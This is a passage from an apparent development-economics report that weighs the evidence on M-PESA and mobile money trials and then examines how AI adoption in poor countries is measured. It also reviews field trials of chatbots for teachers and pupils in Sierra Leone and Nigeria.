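Displacement is harder to dismiss. If a woman opens a stall with M-PESA's help, some of her customers may come from a neighbour's stall. If that neighbour is in the comparison group, the neighbour's loss would add to the programme's measured gain. Suri and Jack did not measure displacement, so the national figure of 194,000 households could be too high even if the comparison between households is sound.

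Debt raises a similar doubt. M-Shwari, a bank account that customers open through M-PESA, offers instant loans, which Bateman and colleagues linked to rising debt and online gambling. A family that borrows to spend will consume more for a while, and a single survey in 2014 cannot show whether the increase lasted. Mobile lending has since become common. In 2024, 32 per cent of Kenyan adults had borrowed from a mobile money provider in the past year, according to World Bank Global Findex figures that Storchi reports.

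Bateman and colleagues also objected that Safaricom made a record profit of $620 million in 2019, much of which went to foreign shareholders. Kenya's government, however, owned 35 per cent of the company, and customers can still gain from the service if they pay less than they once paid a bus driver to carry their money. They also argued that M-PESA helps only people whose relatives have money to send. That must be partly true, but the earlier finding that poorer households gained most in bad years counts against the strong form of the claim. Finally, Bateman and colleagues suggested that the study's funders, including the Gates Foundation, had wanted a positive result, but they offered no direct evidence that this had changed the findings.

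Jack and Suri (2012) had answered similar complaints in a published exchange with critics. They accepted that the poor had been slower than the rich to adopt M-PESA, but wrote that the idea that it hurt the poor "is not borne out in the data". This was four years before the paper that Bateman and colleagues criticised, so the exchange does not address their points about displacement or later debt.

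### What happened when researchers used a lottery

M-PESA spread too fast for a randomised trial. Batista and Vicente ran a randomised trial of mobile money in 102 villages in Mozambique that had never had it. They chose 51 by lottery, recruited one agent in each, and explained the service through a village play, a public meeting and visits to individuals.

In the first year, 77 per cent of the people sampled in those villages made at least one transaction, but only about 54 per cent did so in each of the next two years. The table shows how households in these villages differed from the others.

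| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Household has a migrant | +11.9 points | +14.5 points |
| Household received money from migrants | +32.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Household spending | +35.2% | +24.3% |
| Household farms its own land | −3.9 points | −4.4 points |

Six months after the agents started, a flood hit 69 per cent of the villages. In flooded places, mobile money raised the share of households receiving money from migrants by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points elsewhere. Families with access to mobile money also went hungry less often. These results come from a lottery and support the Kenyan finding on shocks.

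The rise in spending deserves more caution. Some of it probably paid for repairs and medicines after the flood. Customers also moved only about $40 each through mobile money over three years, which seems too little to raise household spending by a quarter or a third, unless much of the extra help arrived by other means. Savings and business activity hardly changed. Villagers used the service mainly to receive money, and more of them left for work elsewhere because they could now send money home, but in Kenya Suri and Jack found no significant change in migration.

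Lee and colleagues studied 815 pairs in Bangladesh, each made up of a very poor rural family and a relative who had moved to Dhaka. Mobile money was already available, and the researchers offered randomly chosen pairs training and help with opening an account, at a cost of less than $12 a family. By the end, 70 per cent of the rural families offered this help were actively using an account, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

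Among active users, migrants sent home 26 per cent more, relative to the pre-trial average, and rural consumption rose by 7.5 per cent. Since the offer raised use by 48 percentage points, the average gain across all families offered help was about 3.6 per cent (7.5 × 0.48). Extreme poverty fell, but the overall rural poverty rate did not change. The migrants saved more but reported worse physical and emotional health, which is consistent with pressure to work longer hours and send more money home. Studies that survey only the receiving families miss this effect on migrants.

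In Uganda, trial results for mobile money are more modest than estimates from ordinary survey data. Munyegera and Matsumoto estimated that mobile money raised consumption by 13 per cent, assuming that distance to an agent was not otherwise related to income. Wieser and co-authors later placed agents by lottery in northern Uganda. In areas far from a bank branch, self-employment outside farming roughly doubled from a low level, and fewer families went very short of food. The trial found no effect on savings or poverty.

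Aker and co-authors tested mobile money in Niger as a way to deliver a charity's emergency grants to poor families after a drought. Families who received the money by phone had diets 9 to 16 per cent more varied than those who collected it in cash. They also saved travelling time, and women seem to have had more control over money that arrived privately. However, the programme had to hand out phones, and the comparison shows only how phone payment helped people who were getting a grant anyway.

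The trials' results are most consistent on transfers and on protection in bad times. They give less support to the idea that mobile money makes people save more or lifts large numbers out of poverty. In Sri Lanka, according to an earlier version of Batista and Vicente's paper (2021), researchers cut the fees for mobile deposits and found that few people took up the offer, mostly women and people who lived far from a bank, and that household savings did not rise.

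### Three countries where it did not catch on

South Africa was one of the first countries to have mobile money, along with the Philippines. Vodacom, the country's largest phone company, launched M-PESA there in 2010 with a local bank and hoped for 10 million customers. It closed the service in 2016, when about 76,000 people were still using it.

Nigeria looked more promising, since it had many phones and few rural bank branches. But in 2009 its central bank barred phone companies from leading mobile money services and licensed banks and independent firms instead. Bahia and colleagues noted that by 2014 hardly any adults used mobile money. The central bank later let phone companies in through special subsidiaries.

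India's central bank did not let customers withdraw cash from phone companies' own electronic wallets, so Vodafone had to run M-PESA there through a bank. Vodafone launched the service nationally in 2013 and closed it in 2019. By then many Indians were making payments by phone through a different system, which moves money directly between bank accounts. The government had prepared for this with a campaign that opened hundreds of millions of basic accounts.

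These differences still show in the regional figures for 2025. Southern Africa, which includes South Africa, has about a seventh of East Africa's population but far less than a seventh of its mobile money.

| Region | Accounts used monthly | Money moved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 193 million | $806 billion |
| West Africa | 104 million | $498 billion |
| Central Africa | 39 million | $105 billion |
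| Southern Africa | 5 million | $8 billion |

### Why it spread in some places

Regulation best explains where mobile money spread and where it failed. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom start M-PESA without a banking licence, as long as it kept customers' money in a trust account at a commercial bank. Evans and Pirchio compared 22 developing countries in 2015 and concluded that heavy regulation, especially a requirement that banks play the central role, generally made mobile money fail. Lashitew and co-authors, who combined cross-country statistics with a history of M-PESA, also attributed much of its success in Kenya to a supportive regulator.

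Permission alone was not enough, though. Mozambique passed a law allowing mobile money in 2004, and mKesh opened in 2011, but most of its first thousand or so agents were in towns, particularly the capital. Batista and Vicente's study used a lottery to choose which villages would get an agent, and access to agents is the only explanation with this kind of evidence. In the 51 comparison villages, no agent opened during the three years of the study, and fewer than 2 per cent of the people surveyed used mobile money in any year. A majority did in the villages where researchers had arranged for an agent.

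Storchi argues that easier rules and larger agent networks go together. In Tanzania the number of agents grew from 2,757 in 2008 to 280,675 in 2016, after the government allowed companies other than banks to issue mobile money and stopped them from tying agents to one provider. In Nigeria the number grew from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022, after the state loosened its licensing rules. Both countries were also changing in other ways during these years, so the new rules may not explain all of the growth.

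A third example is less convincing. Storchi blames Uganda's strict rules for agent inactivity in certain districts, where only 434 of 580 agents were active in 2022. That is about 75%, roughly twice the worldwide share in a typical month of 2025, when 11 million of 30 million registered agents were active.

A dominant phone company seems to have helped at the start. Most Kenyan mobile customers were with Safaricom, so senders and receivers were usually on the same network, and the company could afford to recruit agents before many people used mobile money. But dominance is not essential. Several companies shared the market in Tanzania, and it has one of the highest rates of mobile money use in the world.

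Access to banks explains mobile money's failure in South Africa better than its failure in Nigeria. Most South African adults already had a bank account, and supermarkets offered cheap transfers, so M-PESA met a need that was already largely met. The low take-up of cheap mobile deposits in Sri Lanka fits this explanation too. In rural Nigeria banks were scarce, so a lack of need cannot have been the main reason mobile money failed there.

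Demand for sending money is harder to judge in advance. South Africa had millions of migrant workers with families to support, yet M-PESA failed there. In the poorest districts of north-west Bangladesh, only 5 per cent of households received money from relatives elsewhere in the country in 2005, but sending it was slow and expensive then. Lee and colleagues could not test whether mobile money creates demand where there was none, because every family in their trial already had a relative in Dhaka.

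Comparing countries cannot fully separate these explanations. Strong banks tend to lobby for rules that protect them, so a country with many bank branches is also likely to have a regulator that listens to bankers, which makes the effects of regulation and existing banks hard to tell apart. With only 22 countries, Evans and Pirchio could show which conditions went with failure, but not how much each one mattered.

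### What countries skipped

Mobile money is a clear success in the first sense of leapfrogging, skipping an older technology. Kenyans could pay each other electronically without first having landlines or a network of cash machines. In sub-Saharan Africa, 40 per cent of adults had a mobile money account in 2024, and for half of them it was their only financial account. Across all poor countries, almost 190 million adults had only a mobile money account.

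Countries also skipped banks, but only in part. Mobile money replaced bank branches for moving money, but its providers relied on banks to hold customers' funds and supply agents with notes, and have since turned to them for other services. Of the providers that offer loans, 82 per cent do so through banks or other financial institutions. Transfers from bank accounts into mobile money came to $167 billion in 2025, equal to 38 per cent of the value of cash deposits, up from less than a quarter in 2021.

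One of the two essential requirements for mobile money was a regulator willing to let a phone company handle money, and governments can withdraw that tolerance. Ghana imposed a 1.5 per cent tax on electronic transfers in May 2022, cut it to 1 per cent in January 2023 and repealed it in April 2025 after strong public opposition. GSMA, which campaigns against such taxes, reports that people responded by using mobile money less or splitting up their payments, although the total value of transactions in Ghana kept rising.

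Mobile money also had a network of paid agents. They took in $430 billion in cash in 2025, and cash still accounted for more than half of the money entering mobile accounts that December. The agents' commissions come out of the fees customers pay, and nearly 80 per cent of the providers in GSMA's survey made a profit. The telecentres in Indian villages also had operators, but most could not find a service that enough villagers would pay for.

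An AI service for phones that people already own would share some of these advantages. Smartphone owners would need no new equipment, but most Africans do not have a smartphone, so the service would have to work by text message or voice call to reach as many people as M-PESA did. It would not need cash agents to deliver its answers, although a farmer may still need fertiliser or a doctor to act on them.

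The Bangladeshi trial suggests that a little human help can also matter when the technology is already in place. The families had phones and a working service nearby, but most of those given no help did not use it. Less than $12 of training and help with signing up more than tripled the share who did. M-PESA's agents earned commission on new customers' transactions, which gave them a reason to provide such help. Shopkeepers earn no commission from a free chatbot, so a government or company that wants poor and less educated people to use one may have to pay for the help.

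## Surveys and usage records of AI in poor countries

By the middle of 2026, 16.2 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, meaning chatbots and other software that produce text, images or code. The share in the Global North was 28.8 per cent. Both figures are Microsoft's, as reported by RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The Global South is a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it includes large middle-income countries such as India. In low-income countries, use is lower and much harder to measure. They account for less than 1 per cent of all ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

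### What the figures count

Microsoft starts from a sample of Windows computers whose owners let it collect data, and counts how many of them visit AI websites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company turns this into a share of everyone aged 15 to 64:

AI user share = share of Windows users who use AI × computer ownership × allowance for phones

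Suppose 30 per cent of Windows users use AI in a hypothetical poor country that has the fewest computers per person. The method rescales computer ownership to run from 0.1 to 1, so this country gets 0.1, and 3 per cent of its population is estimated to use AI on a computer. If phones carry three times as much web traffic as computers, another 9 per cent use AI on a phone. Subtracting the people who probably do both (3 per cent of 9 per cent) leaves 11.7 per cent.

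Misra and colleagues set the floor at 0.1 because the results for countries with hardly any computers would otherwise be unrealistically low. But if the right value for the invented country were 0.04, the estimate would be 4.8 per cent, less than half the figure that the floor gives. The phone figure is also a guess. Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use, and admit that this is difficult to check.

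Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives countries with too little data a regional average. In its country table, twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, are listed at 10.1 per cent, and eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, at 7.6 per cent. Rwanda, at 7.2 per cent, is one of the few low-income countries with a figure of its own.

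OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publish usage records for their own products. The figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, come from a sample of messages on accounts that individuals manage for themselves. The World Bank has used data on traffic to ChatGPT's website.

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
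| Microsoft | Estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI | Direct data on phones; most evidence from the poorest countries |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages and weekly users | Other companies' chatbots; business accounts; countries where OpenAI does not operate |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations, relative to working-age population | Other companies' chatbots; most evidence from the poorest countries |
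| World Bank | Visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user | Phone apps; other companies' chatbots |

All four sources are poor at detecting the kinds of use that may matter most in a village. If a family shares one phone and one account, OpenAI counts one user. Records from Windows computers and ChatGPT's website miss chatbots that answer by text message, as well as apps built on the Chinese models that developers can download and run themselves. Microsoft's data on China are also incomplete, which affects the Global South's average because China is such a large part of it. China's measured share rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while India's rose by 1.9.

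### Levels and growth rates

Microsoft's figures support its description of a widening gap in AI use between North and South, but they also show that use has grown at nearly the same rate in both.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
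| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North ÷ South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Over the whole period, the share of people using AI rose by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. When two groups grow at the same rate, the one that started higher gains more users per 100 people. Rwanda and the United States both increased their share by about a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which added 1.2 users per 100 people in Rwanda and 5 in the United States.

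OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) concluded more optimistically that "the adoption gap is closing", because parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania had moved up its ranking of countries by messages per person. A ranking is a poor measure of that gap, because a country can climb from 90th to 80th place while the leaders move further ahead of it. The three biggest climbers were Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, none of which is a low-income country.

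OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that weekly users have grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower human development, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Those countries started from a very low base in July 2023. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 5 while another goes from 10 to 30, the first grows by 400 per cent and the second by 200 per cent, but the gap between them widens from 9 users per 100 people to 25. An earlier OpenAI study found adoption growing over four times faster in low- and middle-income countries than in richer ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening*, but the gap between the two groups could still have widened.

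In January 2026, Anthropic found no sign that countries with low use of Claude were catching up or that countries with high use were pulling away (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*). Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT and appeals more to programmers, so Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right about their own products. Microsoft's estimates, which cover several chatbots, are closer to Anthropic's result because the ratio between North and South has barely moved.

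The difference between middle-income and low-income countries is at least as large as the one between North and South. In the first quarter of 2026, Jordan, at 29.7 per cent, was close to the United States at 31.3. Vietnam was at 26.5 per cent, South Africa 23.1 and India 17.6, but Bangladesh, also a middle-income country, was at only 7.8. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations*, middle-income countries produced more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. High-income countries, with 17 per cent of the world's people, produced most of the rest.

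Countries also differ in how much people use AI. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* measured the computing effort ChatGPT spent on harder questions in the 70 or so countries with the most users, and found that the leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. Some of that difference may fade, because many users in poor countries are new, and OpenAI also found that people who kept using ChatGPT sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

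### People who are already online

The sources disagree most about AI use among people in poor countries who are already online, which matters for deciding whether connectivity is the binding constraint. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), a World Bank data story, reports that in May 2025 the average internet user in a high-income country visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as one in a low-income country, 8 times as often as one in a lower-middle-income country and 3 times as often as one in an upper-middle-income country.

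People in high-income countries visit ChatGPT about 50 times as often per internet user as people in low-income countries. The gap per head of population is about 170 times (50 × 93 ÷ 27), because 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27 per cent in low-income countries. If everyone in low-income countries were connected and the new users visited ChatGPT as rarely as the present ones, the gap per head would still be about 47 times.

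Misra and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They divided the number of AI users by the number of people online in the 15 countries with the lowest internet use, among those with enough data for individual estimates. On average, 23 per cent of people online in these countries used AI, compared with 20 per cent in the other countries. The share was 34 per cent in Zambia and 33 per cent in Pakistan. If these estimates are right, people in these countries take up AI readily once they have a connection.

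Part of the conflict comes from the choice of countries. Microsoft gives only a regional average for most of the poorest countries, so they could not be among the 15. Pakistan, Guatemala and Côte d'Ivoire, three of the countries with high use among people online, are middle-income. Microsoft's floor for computer ownership may also have inflated its figures where computers are rare. The World Bank's figures leave out phone apps, which probably makes use in poor countries look lower than it is.

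The two also measure different things, since Microsoft counts users and the World Bank counts visits. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and someone who uses it all day each count as one user. So AI could have reached a similar share of the people online in rich and poor countries while those in poor countries use it much less. Comin and Mestieri found this pattern for twentieth-century technologies.

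Estimates of AI use in Kenya differ widely. In one international survey, 97.5 per cent of Kenyan adults who were online said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest share in the world. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares this with Microsoft's estimate that 8.7 per cent of working-age Kenyans use AI. Both figures could be true only if about 9 per cent of working-age Kenyans were online, and the actual share is much higher. Online surveys tend to reach keen internet users, who are more likely to have tried AI, while Microsoft may be missing many Kenyans who use it only on a phone. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

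### Income, skills and language

The World Bank says countries need four things to benefit fully from AI: connectivity, computing power, digital skills and "context", meaning data in local languages and about local conditions. Low-income countries are far behind in all four.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 27% |
| People with basic digital skills | 66% | under 5% |
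| Share of the world's data centre capacity | 77% | under 0.1% |

In lower-middle-income countries, 54 per cent of people use the internet. Mahler and colleagues note that nearly half of web addresses are in English. They also found that 5 gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget in low-income countries, where food already takes about 60 per cent.

AI use is higher in richer countries. Misra and colleagues ranked countries by income per person and by AI use, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person uses Claude about 0.7 per cent more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person.

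Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not explain the differences in AI adoption between middle-income countries. Microsoft's figures for Jordan and Bangladesh suggest the same. Policy, language or the kinds of work people do could explain much of the variation.

Some of the correlations also result from how the measures are calculated. Microsoft calculates AI use partly from computer ownership, which is closely tied to income, so its measure would rise with income even if Windows users everywhere used AI at the same rate. The figure for basic digital skills has a similar problem. Mahler and colleagues describe it as an estimate of how many people used things like email, web search and online transactions, so anyone without a connection counts as unskilled, even if they could learn these tasks quickly.

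Microsoft's figures can be used to attribute most of the gap in AI use between the North and the South to either internet access or basic digital skills. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5 per cent of people in the North used AI and 15.4 per cent in the South did, a gap of 12.1 points. Internet use was 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. If the South's internet users had taken up AI at the same rate as the North's, 20.1 per cent of people in the South would have used it, still 7.4 points short of the North. This calculation attributes those 7.4 points to internet access. The same calculation with basic digital skills, which 70.1 per cent of people had in the North and 48.2 per cent in the South, attributes 8.6 points to skills.

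The two shares add up to more than the whole gap because they overlap, as few people gain digital skills without going online. Neither share predicts what would happen if a government improved only internet access or only digital skills. The calculation leaves out institutions. Microsoft attributes the gap to electricity, internet access and digital skills together, which is a fair description but does not show which of them a government should improve first.

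Language is the one factor that sometimes changes while the others stay the same, because a new model can be much better in a country's language. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean, and the share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 37.1 per cent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Japan's share rose from 16.7 to 22.5 per cent as models improved in Japanese.

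This suggests that language was holding back use in two rich countries that had nearly everything else AI use requires. But new models also bring other attractions, such as image generation, and Japan introduced national AI policies at about the same time. Use also grew quickly in poorer Asian countries, by 36 per cent in Thailand and 31 per cent in Laos, though from low levels. In Laos it reached only 7.8 per cent of people.

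The evidence for the poorest countries is weaker. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* states that countries where people mostly speak languages with little digital text have lower AI use, even after allowing for income and internet access, and gives Malawi and Laos as examples. Laos has its own estimate, but Malawi's figure is identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it is not evidence about the effect of Malawi's languages. OpenAI's records show that, among languages with at least a million users, the less-served languages Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share of ChatGPT users the most since July 2023. A better test would compare AI use among speakers of different languages within one country, before and after a model learned one of them.

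### AI by text message in Sierra Leone

In Sierra Leone, the phone company Africell runs AfriGPT, a service designed to let people use AI without mobile data or a smartphone. Customers can hold unlimited conversations with an AI model by text message. The Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers are studying the service, says it handles more than 6,000 interactions a day there.

If poor connectivity explains low use, people should start using AI once they no longer need data or a smartphone. Some have, but 6,000 interactions a day in a country of more than 8 million is less than one for every 1,300 people. An interaction may be a single message or a whole conversation, and if most are single messages, a few hundred enthusiasts could account for a large part of the total. M-PESA's text menu worked on the same cheap phones and reached nearly every household in Kenya, though it had agents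 to sign people up and solved a problem they were already paying to solve.

Low use would not prove that skills are the constraint. Customers may not use the service because they can't read or write, don't know it exists, don't trust its answers or have no question they think a machine can answer. A phone with another company's SIM card may also be unable to reach it.

The Oxford researchers can learn much more from the chat histories and customer records Africell is sharing with them. In the first phase they will compare what people ask AfriGPT with what people ask ChatGPT and Claude, and examine whether people use it instead of web search. The most useful thing to learn will be who the users are. If most of them already buy data and own a smartphone, AfriGPT has given connected people another way to do what they could already do. If many have never been online, a lack of data and smartphones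 was keeping people from using such services.

In the second phase, the researchers plan randomised trials of how the chatbot affects access to information, learning and skills. These trials will be more informative about the binding constraint if one group gets only the service and another also gets help using it. The Bangladeshi trial of mobile money showed how much difference such help can make.

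### Who uses it at work, and whether women do

People who use AI at work in poorer countries are mostly those whose jobs already involve computers or a lot of writing. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* analysed a week of Claude conversations from November 2025. In middle-income countries, tasks typical of information technology workers made up 48 per cent of use and those typical of teachers 24 per cent. In high-income countries, these two groups of tasks made up just over half. Relative to working-age population, high-income countries used Claude about four times as much as middle-income ones. The paper excluded low-income countries because they had too few conversations.

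This fits Toyama's view that technology goes first to people who are already capable. It also fits a simpler explanation, that AI has been more useful to programmers than to people who sell vegetables. Mahler and colleagues point out that measures of how many jobs AI could affect assume that people in poor countries do the same tasks as Americans with the same job title, which probably exaggerates how useful AI would be to them.

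Low use can therefore reflect low demand, which none of the three explanations covers. In that case, a government that responded by building phone masts or offering training would see use rise less than it hoped.

There is less evidence on firms. Job advertisements for people with generative AI skills increased ninefold worldwide between 2021 and 2024, and about one in five were in middle-income countries. These advertisements come from employers large enough to hire specialists, so they are weak evidence of AI use in the small and informal businesses where most people in poor countries work. OpenAI's country figures exclude business accounts. Misra and colleagues note that industry surveys of firms' use do not measure use by individuals in different countries, so the two kinds of evidence cannot be combined.

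Schooling is the other main use. Anthropic (2026) found that the share of Claude conversations about coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person. Students and teachers may therefore have brought AI into many schools before any ministry decided to introduce it.

OpenAI uses first names to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a woman or a man. People with typically female names now account for more than half of use worldwide. Men's share of use is highest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. Women use ChatGPT more than men in Brazil, Colombia and Namibia, so they also take it up in countries that are not rich.

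Names are a rough guide to users' gender. OpenAI leaves out countries where it cannot classify at least half of the names, and a woman who borrows her husband's phone and account counts as a man. The countries where men make up the largest share of users include some where women have less access to phones, money and schooling, so the gap in AI use there may come from those earlier gaps. A survey would have to compare men and women who own similar phones to tell whether AI adds a further gap.

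### Spending on AI, and control of the channel

Governments that want more of their people to use AI can pay for data centres and chips, devices for schools, or licences that give teachers and officials a better chatbot. Each removes a different shortage. As with the earlier programmes, each purchase is hardware-first, or the software equivalent, if the government expects people to use what it buys with little else provided.

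Data centres come closest to the old hardware-first pattern. The United States has about 20,000 times as many servers per person as low-income countries have. But computing power is the one foundation of AI that a country can easily rent from abroad, as Mahler and colleagues point out, and a student in Lagos can use ChatGPT without a server in Nigeria. A national data centre may be worth building to keep medical records under national law or to avoid depending on a few foreign companies, a risk the World Bank takes seriously, but it will not bring people online who cannot afford a phone.

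School devices have by far the longest record. Malawi's tablet programme avoids Peru's worst mistakes and includes a randomised trial led by Gray-Lobe. The tablets run older adaptive software, not a chatbot, so the results will show whether a government can run such a programme, but will be only indirect evidence of whether an AI tutor would help.

A chatbot licence for a whole school system is easier to buy than either of these, but the money is also easier to waste. OpenAI already offers a free version of ChatGPT and a cheap paid one, so a licence mostly gives higher usage limits and stronger models to people who already have a device and a connection. That may suit teachers, who are among the heaviest users, but it would do nothing for a school without electricity.

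Licences are unusually easy to evaluate. The supplier records every use, and a ministry that cannot train all its teachers at once could decide by lottery which schools go first, as Andhra Pradesh did to decide which areas got smartcards first. Signing a contract for every school at the same time would leave no schools to compare with. The World Bank advises governments to test and evaluate AI tools before buying them on a large scale.

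AfriGPT is different because a phone company, Africell, supplies it and no government has to buy anything. The planned trials will make it one of the better-tested services. However, Africell decides whether the service continues, what it costs and who can study it.

AI services on messaging apps also depend on the company that controls access, and on a larger scale. Many people who go online by phone spend much of their time in these apps, and a chatbot there needs no new app and little data. Kenyan maize farmers could get advice through WhatsApp only because Meta, which owns it, let outside software answer messages. Meta can change its terms or prices, or favour its own chatbot. A messaging company could hold back AI services much as Nigeria's central bank held back mobile money for years by keeping phone companies out, but without any public decision.

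A health ministry that builds an advice line can limit the risk by offering the same service by text message, voice call and more than one messaging app. The World Bank advises countries to make sure their national systems work with several platforms and providers. This costs more at the start, and a phone company can still raise the price of a text message.

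## Field trials of AI tools in poor countries

Researchers have run trials in schools, small businesses and clinics, mostly in Africa, to find out whether AI tools help the people who use them, which usage records don't show. The trials differ in how much support came with the AI. Some gave people little more than a number to message on WhatsApp, while others added devices, trained teachers and an assistant in every school. If AI follows the pattern of the laptop programmes, people given little beyond access should benefit little, and those given more support should benefit more.

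### A chatbot that needs very little data

Researchers studied a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone. Over 17 months, 529 teachers sent it 40,350 questions, and every month more of them used AI than web search for help with teaching. They asked for a fact or an explanation of a concept in about 69 per cent of conversations, and for help with lesson plans or tests in 11 per cent.

To compare the chatbot with the web, the researchers entered a sample of the teachers' questions into the local version of Google, using software that imitated a cheap phone in Freetown. Loading one of the resulting web pages took 2,499 kilobytes of data on average, about 3,100 times as much as the 0.8 kilobytes needed to receive a chatbot answer. Web pages carry images, advertisements and code, and these were also longer, at 3,311 words against 156 for a chatbot answer.

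Mobile data cost $1.01 a gigabyte, so a thousand web pages cost $2.41 to load. The data for a thousand chatbot answers cost less than a tenth of a cent, but computing brought the total to $30.70 in early 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024. The latest estimate is that an answer costs 98 per cent less than a web page, including computing.

The saving for each teacher is tiny, though. Assuming all 529 had the chatbot throughout, each asked about 4.5 questions a month, and loading one web page per question would have cost about a cent a month. Speed probably mattered more, because a large page loads slowly on a weak connection. When the researchers asked teachers why they chose the chatbot over search, 85 per cent said it gave a useful answer right away, and 65 per cent said it worked better with their internet access.

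The researchers also had 25 teachers from around the world rate responses to 100 of the questions without knowing whether each response came from the chatbot or a web page. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's answers scored 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness. The raters thought 10 per cent of the chatbot's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31 per cent of the web pages. The comparison slightly disadvantages web search, since people who search usually look at several pages, and the raters saw the text of only one per question. The researchers found at least three false answers among the chatbot's 100. A newer model answered those three questions correctly.

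Only 2 per cent of the web pages came from Sierra Leone. The education ministry publishes lesson plans online, but mostly as documents formatted for printing, some over a hundred pages long. A chatbot can condense the same material into a few sentences that fit on a phone screen.

These results are good evidence that using AI by text message or chat app removes most of the data cost of looking something up. The researchers measured use and the quality of answers but did not compare the teachers' classes with other classes, so the results do not show whether pupils learned more. Skill may also matter. Teachers with more education seemed to use the chatbot more, and during pilots some teachers struggled to phrase questions it could answer until they had some training.

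### Gemini in mathematics lessons

A second study in Sierra Leone did measure learning. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial that the company ran with Fab AI, an education technology organisation. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported secondary schools. Within each school and grade, a lottery gave half the classes Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly responds with questions and hints instead of solutions.

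Teachers used the tool for eight weeks in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons, so pupils got no extra teaching time. The teacher began each lesson by explaining its aim. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from questions the teacher had written, and afterwards the class discussed what they had found. A monitor stationed at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Teachers of the comparison classes had the same day of training as those using the tool, so the result does not simply reflect the training.

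Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher in mathematics at the end of the trial. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 48 classes, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The test was fair because an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote it and scored it without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics taught during the trial, and half covered older or broader material.

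Google equates the eight-week gain of 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. That number of years is high because pupils in poor countries usually learn little in a year, only 0.15 to 0.22 SD by Google's figures. A better comparison is with other education trials, whose median effect in Evans and Yuan's collection was 0.10 SD.

About 69 per cent of pupils completed the 12 hours of Gemini use that the researchers had asked for, and average use was about 15 hours. Google calculates that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD, which is roughly the trial's overall effect of 0.26 SD divided by 0.69. It also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, or 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The lower figure is easier to believe, because the higher one assumes that a pupil who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing.

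Stronger pupils gained much more than weaker ones. The effect of Gemini was 0.195 SD larger for each SD that a pupil's first test score was above the average, so it was about 0.45 SD for pupils who started one SD above the average and about 0.06 SD for those who started one SD below. Google's researchers suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker pupils back, and some teachers mentioned gaps in literacy. Google says it wants weaker pupils to gain more than stronger ones, and that more capable models will not achieve this by themselves.

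### English after school in Benin City

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a similar approach in Nigeria, but outside lesson time. In June and July 2024, a World Bank team offered first-year senior secondary pupils, typically 15 years old, two 90-minute English sessions a week for six weeks. The pupils came from nine state schools in Benin City that already had computer labs. About half of those eligible volunteered, and the researchers chose participants from the volunteers by lottery.

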